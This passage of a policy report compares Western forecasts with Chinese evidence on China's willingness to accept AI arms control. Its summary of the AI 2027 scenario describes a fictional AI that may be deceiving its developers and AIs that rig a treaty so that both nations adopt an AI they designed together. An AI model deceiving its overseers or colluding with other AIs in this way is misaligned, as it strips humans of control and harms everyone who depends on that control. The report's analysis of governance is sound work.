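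The text weakened during the last night. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames Russia and the United States and does not name China among the countries that weakened the text.

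Under the final decision, government experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that only after the experts finish drafting will states decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a nonbinding framework. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the result a "significant achievement", though she admitted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

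China seems to have been more open to a treaty than Russia or the United States. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, lists China with European and NATO states among those that "expressed support or willingness" for a new protocol. But it also lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that resisted a binding law and preferred a nonbinding agreement. A country could therefore express willingness without wanting to be bound, and it is unclear whether China wanted to be bound.

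China's willingness also carried little risk, because Russia was likely to block a strong mandate whatever China did, and the protocol China had proposed in 2022 would exempt most weapons. The position may still be sincere, since China has supported some kind of ban since 2018. The next two years will be a better test, because the experts will have to decide what the instrument covers.

Løvold argues that states serious about the problem will now have to pursue rules outside the convention, as they did with landmines and cluster munitions. China joined neither of those treaties and prefers the convention, where it has a veto.

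### How far the commitments go

The table sorts the official positions by the levels of commitment used throughout.

| Date | Position or event | Form | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Paper on military AI | China's proposal | Shared principle |
| August 2022 | Paper on autonomous weapons | China's proposal | Ban on a use, for a very narrow class |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | China's proposal | Shared principle |
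| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Joint text | Shared principle |
| November 2024 | Human control of nuclear weapons | Statement with the United States | Shared principle |
| November 2025 | Arms control white paper | China's policy paper | Shared principle |
| 2026 | A Coruña declaration | Refused | None |
| May 2026 | Agreement to open official talks | Announced by both governments | Confidence-building measure |
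| July 2026 | Xi's Shanghai address | Speech | Shared principle |
| September 2026 | TC260 on self-improving AI | Technical document | None |
| September 2026 | Channel for AI incidents | Announced by both governments | Confidence-building measure |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's oral account | Shared principle, if Beijing confirms it |
| November 2026 | Work on rules for autonomous weapons | Decision by 128 states | None yet |

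Beijing has proposed one kind of ban, but it has agreed with other governments only on shared principles and confidence-building measures. Nothing in the table limits frontier AI development or allows inspections. The security scholars at CISS don't propose either, while the scientists who signed the statements on red lines go further.

China's choices may depend more on who writes the rules than on how demanding the commitment is. In A Coruña, Beijing refused a declaration of principles, which is usually the easiest thing to sign. The declaration came from a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea had started outside the United Nations. A few months later, Beijing agreed to official talks and then to an incident channel that it had an equal part in designing.

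### Did expert writing anticipate any of this?

In 2020, Long and Xu recommended a ban with a definition that spared existing weapons. China's 2022 paper fits that advice, but China had already submitted its five-part definition in 2018, so their article cannot have inspired that definition. They may simply have been defending existing policy. The separate class of "acceptable" weapons came after their article and spares existing systems more openly, so it may have been influenced by their advice, although there is no direct evidence of this.

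Their prediction about the major powers has proved more accurate. They expected military interests to outweigh the desire for arms control, and in November 2026 resistance from military powers did prevent a mandate for a treaty. But Russia and the United States did most of the blocking, so China did not have to reveal how much it would have accepted.

The refusal in A Coruña is a closer match. In 2023, Zhu and Su of CISS worried that the United States might gain influence by defining "responsible AI" first. Three years later, Jin attributed the refusal partly to doubts about "responsible use" and fear of Western dominance. Readers of Zhu and Su would have had good reason to expect trouble over a declaration built around the word "responsible".

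Experts also called for official talks before the presidents agreed in May 2026 to open them. Zhu wanted military AI on the official agenda in 2021. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos in January 2026 for the official AI dialogue to resume, and Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at Munich the next month.

This sequence is weak evidence that the experts foresaw the talks. If experts repeat a recommendation for five years, it will precede the event whenever that happens. Their calls therefore showed that talks were acceptable in Beijing, but not when they would happen, which also depended on Washington.

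The incident channel is the best evidence that the unofficial talks were useful, because it resembles what Qi and Xiao had recommended. The experts' nuclear proposals have had less success. The reported results of the two autumn summits include neither Jiang's proposed pledge not to attack AI inside the other country's nuclear command systems nor the proposed ban on nuclear weapons aboard unmanned platforms.

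Of the ten proposals in the CISS essays and Xiao's September article, only Qi's channel and Xiao's contact points closely match something that both governments have announced. Qi's minimal principle for AI-enabled weapons would be another match if Beijing confirmed Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting. Neither of the two clear matches restricts any weapon or model, so expert writing has so far been a better guide to how China will communicate than to what it will give up.

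### Why experts and officials agree

One possible reason for the matches is that scholars and think tanks influence policy. Mokry traced cases of this in foreign policy, CISS does commissioned research for the Foreign Ministry, and unofficial talks let officials see how Americans respond to an idea before adopting it.

Shared briefings could produce the same result. Sun's suggestions appeared in China Daily on the day Xi landed, by which time officials would normally have settled most of the summit's results, so the article is very unlikely to have put the channel on the agenda. Sun may have heard what the governments were planning, or repeated an idea that CISS had promoted for months. China Daily, which is state-owned, also had a reason to print suggestions that Beijing was about to accept.

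Experts may instead follow policy. On 13 May, as Trump's visit began, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations argued that China and the United States should build "constructive strategic stability", and treated AI as one area for doing so. Four months later, China Daily paraphrased Sun as describing the task of building a "constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability". The two institutes are unlikely to have come up with such similar phrases independently. Probably, either both were using official language or the newspaper introduced it when paraphrasing Sun.

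Disagreement with the official line is more informative than agreement because it is harder to attribute to official briefing. Beijing insists that the United Nations should be at the centre of AI governance. But Yang reports in *‘Machine warfare is coming’* that Zhou Bo told an audience at Tsinghua that China and the United States should lead the rule-making as the dominant AI powers. China has moved closer to Zhou's view in practice by holding official talks with Washington, though its officials still put the United Nations first in their speeches.

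At the same event, Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define. He hoped China and the United States would take up the idea. The moratorium would limit development. If a Chinese security scholar with official ties argued for it in print, that would be stronger evidence of a change in thinking than another call for dialogue.

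The incident channel may eventually provide a better test of influence. Qi's proposed standard message has five parts, from the time window to the steps taken to contain the problem. If the channel's published terms include the same five parts, that would be good evidence that Qi's proposal had shaped what Beijing accepted, because officials could easily have thought of a hotline without reading Qi but would be much less likely to choose those parts by chance.

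## How Western portrayals compare with the Chinese evidence

Western researchers have described, sometimes month by month, how Beijing would respond to a proposal to limit frontier AI. Some are forecasting, some are drafting plans that work only if China agrees, and others are arguing about whether Washington should seek an agreement at all. All of them make claims about what Beijing is willing to do, which can be checked against what Chinese officials and experts have written.

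### Seven proposals in AI 2027

The best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads the race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at every intellectual task. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about two months behind. In October 2027 a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using an AI that may be deceiving OpenBrain. The story then splits into a race ending, in which the committee keeps using the AI, and a slowdown ending, in which it stops to investigate. The AI Futures Project thought the race ending more plausible and recommended neither.

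| Date in the story | Ending | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | Both | China sounds out American diplomats about an arms control treaty | Washington shows no interest |
| November 2027 | Race | China offers "unprecedented concessions" for a treaty to pause development | The American president refuses |
| 2029 | Race | Both countries replace their AIs with one their AIs have designed together | Both accept, but the AIs have rigged the deal |
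| December 2027 | Slowdown | China wants a mutual slowdown | No agreement |
| June 2028 | Slowdown | The United States asks for the weights of China's model, the numbers that make it up | China refuses |
| June 2028 | Slowdown | China runs American-designed tests in its own data centres | China agrees |
| July 2028 | Slowdown | Both countries switch to chips that run only a treaty-enforcing AI | Both accept |

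China is keener on a deal than the United States for most of the story. In the race ending, China's leader fears that the United States could use superior AI to bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with evidence that AI may pursue its own goals. In the slowdown ending, China fears that the American lead will become permanent and considers going to war if it cannot get a slowdown. The December talks fail because neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither trusts the proposed checks. Washington turns down the pause in the race ending, although Americans often object that China would never agree to one.

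The AI Futures Project does not say what the "unprecedented concessions" are, so the offer cannot be tested. China might be offering to admit foreign inspectors to every data centre, or to give way on trade or Taiwan.

*AI 2027* describes more specific checks. Negotiators consider using spies and satellites, having inspectors confirm that AI chips are switched off, attaching monitoring devices to the chips, and questioning officials with AI lie detectors. The AIs in the story expect the devices to work if each country lets the other help design them, supervise their installation and send inspectors regularly. That arrangement would count as inspection, the deepest of the five levels of commitment.

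The portrayal of China's behaviour in June 2028 fits the evidence well. China refuses to share the weights because it suspects a trick, but it runs the tests on its own computers. In their London statement of April 2026, Chinese and Western scientists similarly asked each leading AI country to build its own capacity to test models, and China's 2022 paper on autonomous weapons left safeguards to each government.

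Only a month later, however, China agrees to replace its chips under international monitoring because superhuman AIs negotiate the treaty and persuade both governments to accept it. Current writing by Chinese officials and scholars cannot show whether that would happen.

### A plan that needs China's consent

In July 2026 the same group published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the plan as slowing everything down so that superintelligence arrives in 2040. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's announcement, describes the plan as "a recommendation, not a prediction" and states that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend".

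In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026) explains that the plan assumes America makes wise choices, but that other countries still have to behave believably. (Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some of the text of Plan A.) China's consent is therefore a claim about how Beijing would really respond, even though the plan as a whole is not a forecast.

In *Executive summary*, by hardlyworking1, an American president proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly, and China accepts. Each country first declares its computing infrastructure. The world then pauses new training runs during long negotiations. Training resumes under a regime called Total Research Transparency, in which frontier companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. Both countries also accept a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together.

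Alexander gives two motives for China to agree. Its leaders share American worries that AI is disrupting society and might even threaten human survival. They also believe they are losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them.

To check the deal, auditors from both countries would monitor the few factories that make AI chips and trace existing chips through sales records and power use. The AI Futures Project estimates that the auditors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Those chips would go to licensed data centres that the other country could inspect. The group calculates that a country that hid the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

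Alexander calls such an agreement "trustless" because each country could safely assume that the other wanted to cheat. Friedman disagrees in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, and argues that governments would still have to trust the declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors, and trust each other not to use inspections for spying. China's cyberspace regulator showed a similar worry when it summoned Nvidia in 2025.

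Supporters of the plan are also not certain that China would agree. *A short summary of AI 2040* puts the failure of the initial treaty first among seven possible roadblocks. In the LessWrong discussion *AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal*, one defender of the plan conceded that if China caught up, or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, this "significantly undermines our argument" for why it would want a deal. Chinese security writers such as Ding and Jiang fear American AI weapons and surveillance, but do not describe a gap of a few months between general-purpose models as fatal.

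In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists "China would never do it" among the most common criticisms and answers, "Not with that attitude." His reply is a reasonable argument for asking Beijing, but not evidence of how Beijing would respond.

### Treaties that begin with a signature

Other researchers take China's participation in an agreement as given. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while still allowing people to use today's safe applications. The draft includes verification because neither country would trust the other to comply. China would therefore have to accept outside checks as well as limits on development.

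In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a cap on training compute, and asks when they should relax it. He recommends keeping the cap for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for continuing development. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, and he suggests four months' notice. Without a way to shut down each other's computers, signatories would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

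Finke also assumes that governments signing a cap would take AI as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s. One reason he gives is that leading AI figures from both countries signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Their signatures are weak evidence of Beijing's views, because a signature may not even reflect the priorities of the signatory's own institution, as the case of CAICT showed. His other reason is that governments willing to negotiate a cap would probably share the belief. That is plausible, but it would still require evidence that the governments are willing to negotiate.

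Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains more fully why a country might join. Under the proposal, an international agency would certify national rules on frontier AI, and only countries with certified rules could import the most advanced chips. China would have to choose between accepting the agency's oversight and going without those imports.

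Beijing does want the American restrictions lifted. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Americans brought technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy experts who hoped to end export controls. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Asia Society, 2026) reports that Chinese contacts said export controls and the Entity List were now their main grievance. The goodwill gesture they most often requested was removing Chinese companies from that list.

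But Belfield would still threaten to cut off chips to those who stay outside, and Chinese writers already call such restrictions containment. Belfield also uses the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model, while Su and Jia warn that copying it could leave latecomers with fewer rights. Beijing might therefore reject the terms even if it wants the chips.

### One speech, two readings

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should agree on a global framework for governing AI "as soon as possible". China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization there. MIRI quotes Li's remark in its list of promising signals, as evidence that China wants to coordinate. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, which the National Institute for Public Policy, an American security think tank,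 published in July 2026. They treat the proposed organisation as an attempt by Beijing to write the rules.

MIRI's strongest argument is that Washington cannot use Chinese silence as an excuse for not asking. Xi, Li and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang have all publicly called for AI rules, and TC260, the standards committee, has warned that AI may develop beyond human control. Because China's leaders have described the danger themselves, Chinese diplomats could discuss limits without contradicting them. MIRI's list of examples supports this argument well, and two of the examples go beyond calls for talks. Xi agreed with Biden on human control of nuclear weapons, and Zeng Yi signed, as an individual, the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

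The list omits contrary evidence. MIRI quotes the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative's passage on an international institution, but not its passages on every country's equal right to develop AI or on "unilateral coercive measures". It does not mention that China refused to sign the 2026 A Coruña declaration on military AI. It names the leaders of China's AI safety association and cites the study by Singer and colleagues, but omits the study's finding that the association showed few signs of power over Chinese developers.

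MIRI has also improved the list over time. In July 2026 it described a quotation from Xi as a warning that AI could escape human control. By October it had removed that description and left readers to judge the quotation. The list still lacks some of the best evidence for MIRI's position, the Beijing and Venice statements of 2024, in which Yao, Xue and Zeng supported limits on what developers may build.

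Dodge and Hochberg argue that China strongly prefers AI arms control because it plans to cheat and because slowing everyone else would help it catch up. Their strongest point, which does not depend on knowing China's intentions, is that American courts and regulators would make American companies obey a treaty, while in China the Party could decide whether anyone enforced it. The fear of cheating also has precedent, since the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 convention that banned such weapons.

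They rely on China's July 2025 action plan and the proposed organisation, and do not discuss what Chinese scholars write about arms control. Long and Xu's advice to seek a ban without restricting China in the meantime would have helped them, as would Ding and Jiang's hope that international rules would constrain the United States. Both articles show that Chinese experts consider relative advantage, but neither recommends breaking an agreement.

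China's refusal to sign the declaration in A Coruña is a problem for the argument that it wants arms control in order to cheat. The declaration had no inspections, so a government planning to cheat should have been happy to sign. Jin Liang, a reporter for the Party newspaper, explained that China refused because it wanted freedom to develop and deploy military AI. This suggests that Beijing takes at least some promises seriously enough to avoid making them.

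Dodge and Hochberg also call meaningful verification "almost impossible", since the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack. This is a good objection to rules about how people use a model, but a weaker one to a cap on the largest training runs. They want Washington to control chips and describe hardware as the most visible part of the supply chain, though they add that smugglers get around current controls. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing these arguments and their account of Li's proposal, but the arguments still have to be judged on their merits.

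### The claims side by side

| Portrayed claim | Chinese evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* and MIRI: Beijing is willing to negotiate | Li Qiang, July 2025; Xiao, September 2026; the incident channel, September 2026 | Supports it |
| *AI 2027*: Beijing asks for a treaty to pause frontier AI | Zeng, March 2023, supported a pause as an individual; the official papers of 2021 to 2025 do not propose one | Does not reach it |
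| Plan A and Scher and colleagues: China accepts a limit on development | The Beijing and Venice statements, 2024, support limits; the CISS essays, June 2026, propose none | Supports it for some scientists, does not reach the government |
| Plan A: China admits American auditors to its data centres | The Venice statement, September 2024, supports research on checks; Ding and Jiang, 2025, doubt that inspections of military AI would work | Does not reach it |
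| *AI 2027*: China keeps its weights secret but tests its own model | China's paper, August 2022; the London statement, April 2026 | Supports it |
| Belfield: chips could persuade China to accept oversight | Sun, 2025, links cooperation to chip controls; Su and Jia, 2025, reject the nuclear model | Supports the wish for chips, contradicts the form of the deal |
| *AI 2027* and Plan A: fear of losing control is a motive | Yao, 2024; Xi, July 2026; TC260, September 2026; but CAICT, November 2025, gives it medium-to-low priority | Supports the fear, does not reach its effect on a treaty |
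| Dodge and Hochberg: relative advantage is a motive | Long and Xu, 2020; Ding and Jiang, 2025 | Supports it, alongside other motives |
| Dodge and Hochberg: China plans to cheat | Long and Xu, 2020, advise against restraint before a treaty, not cheating on one | Does not reach it |
| Dodge and Hochberg: China strongly prefers AI arms control | The refusal in A Coruña, 2026; Jin, 2026 | Contradicts it as a general claim |
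| *AI 2027*: the two countries go from deadlock to a treaty in about a month | More than two years between the official AI talks of 2024 and 2026; four months from the May 2026 summit to the incident channel | Contradicts it for normal conditions |

The evidence on negotiation is the strongest because people outside the government anticipated what happened. In April 2026 an American delegation visited Shanghai and Beijing for the Institute for Security and Technology, and it reported in the institute's *Ahead of Beijing* that there was a basis for structured dialogue. In May the American and Chinese presidents agreed to open such a dialogue.

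Supporters of the talks expected much less than a treaty. In September, the Center for American Progress (2026) wrote that nobody should expect the next session to produce one, but it wanted the two governments to start discussing how to slow frontier AI development. The incident channel the governments agreed to that month does not restrict any models.

Chinese experts have published so little about foreign auditors in data centres that the evidence on inspection is thin. The claim that China would cheat is even harder to test, because Chinese journals would be unlikely to publish a plan to break a treaty. The absence of such a plan is therefore only weak evidence that China would comply.

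### What Chinese readers are told

Many of these texts are in English or come from meetings with foreigners, so their authors may be telling outsiders what they want to hear. If so, they would probably promise less in Chinese than in English. The evidence from four texts that exist in both languages is mixed.

| Text | English version | Chinese version | Which is firmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford statement, October 2023 | AI "may" pose an existential risk | AI will pose one, and developers need regulators' approval | Chinese |
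| AI safety association's proposals, February 2025 | Thresholds for early warning | Early warning, without thresholds | English |
| Defence ministry, March 2026 | All relevant weapon systems under human control | People should lead in military uses of AI | English |
| Sun, June 2026 | A multilateral understanding on nuclear weapons | Binding norms that could cover other strategic weapons | Chinese |

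The scientists and Sun went further in Chinese, while the ministry and the state-backed association went further in English. With only four Chinese-English pairs, this could be chance or careless translation. It still suggests that official promises made in English warrant more caution than the unofficial proposals, because the scientists and Sun were willing to give Chinese readers stronger versions.

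Articles published only in Chinese also support arms control, since Ding and Jiang's nuclear proposals go further than the CISS essays. But a reader of only the English essays would miss how firmly some Chinese experts want China to arm itself in the meantime.

Xi's statements show a similar difference in emphasis. In April 2025, according to the Jamestown Foundation (2025), he urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Fifteen months later, he spoke to an international audience in Shanghai about the need to prevent loss of control. But according to the official Chinese account of the Politburo session, he also called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response there, and he listed the same measures in Shanghai. He therefore raised safety with domestic as well as foreign audiences, though he did not say in either speech whether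 safety or advantage would take priority if they conflicted.

The comparison does not entirely rule out the possibility that proposals written in Chinese are signals to Washington, because foreign analysts read Chinese journals and Chinese authorities know this.

### What a crisis would change

Another objection, which is harder to answer, is that Chinese authors write about today's conditions, while *AI 2027* and Plan A describe governments that have watched AI take over AI research and begun to fear for their survival. A leader who would reject a ceiling in 2026 might ask for one in 2028 under those conditions.

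Crises have sped up arms control before. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In July 1963, they and Britain took only ten days in Moscow to complete a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. But diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and they left out underground tests largely because they still could not agree on inspections. China denounced the treaty and tested its first nuclear weapon the following year.

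A crisis can also make Beijing less willing to talk. In August 2022 China cancelled several military dialogues with the United States after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Six months later its defence minister declined the American call about the balloon. These episodes may be poor guides to an AI emergency, because they were disputes between the two countries, whereas an AI that nobody controlled would threaten both. But each government might first suspect the other of causing the emergency.

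Some Chinese texts deal with emergencies, including Zhou Hui's proposed suspension power, the World Internet Conference committee's emergency protocols and the call by China's UN ambassador for a stop button. These proposals show that stopping AI in an emergency is an acceptable idea in China. None includes a recommendation that Beijing stop its own projects as part of a deal with Washington, or let Americans check that it had.

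The crisis objection hardly affects the finding that China will negotiate, since it is already doing so. It matters most for limits on development and for speed, because a frightened government could change its mind about both within weeks. A crisis could make inspection more or less acceptable, since each government would want better proof that the other had stopped but would also be guarding systems far more valuable than today's. On these points, the Chinese evidence can show how far Beijing would have to move from its present position, but not whether a crisis would move it that far.
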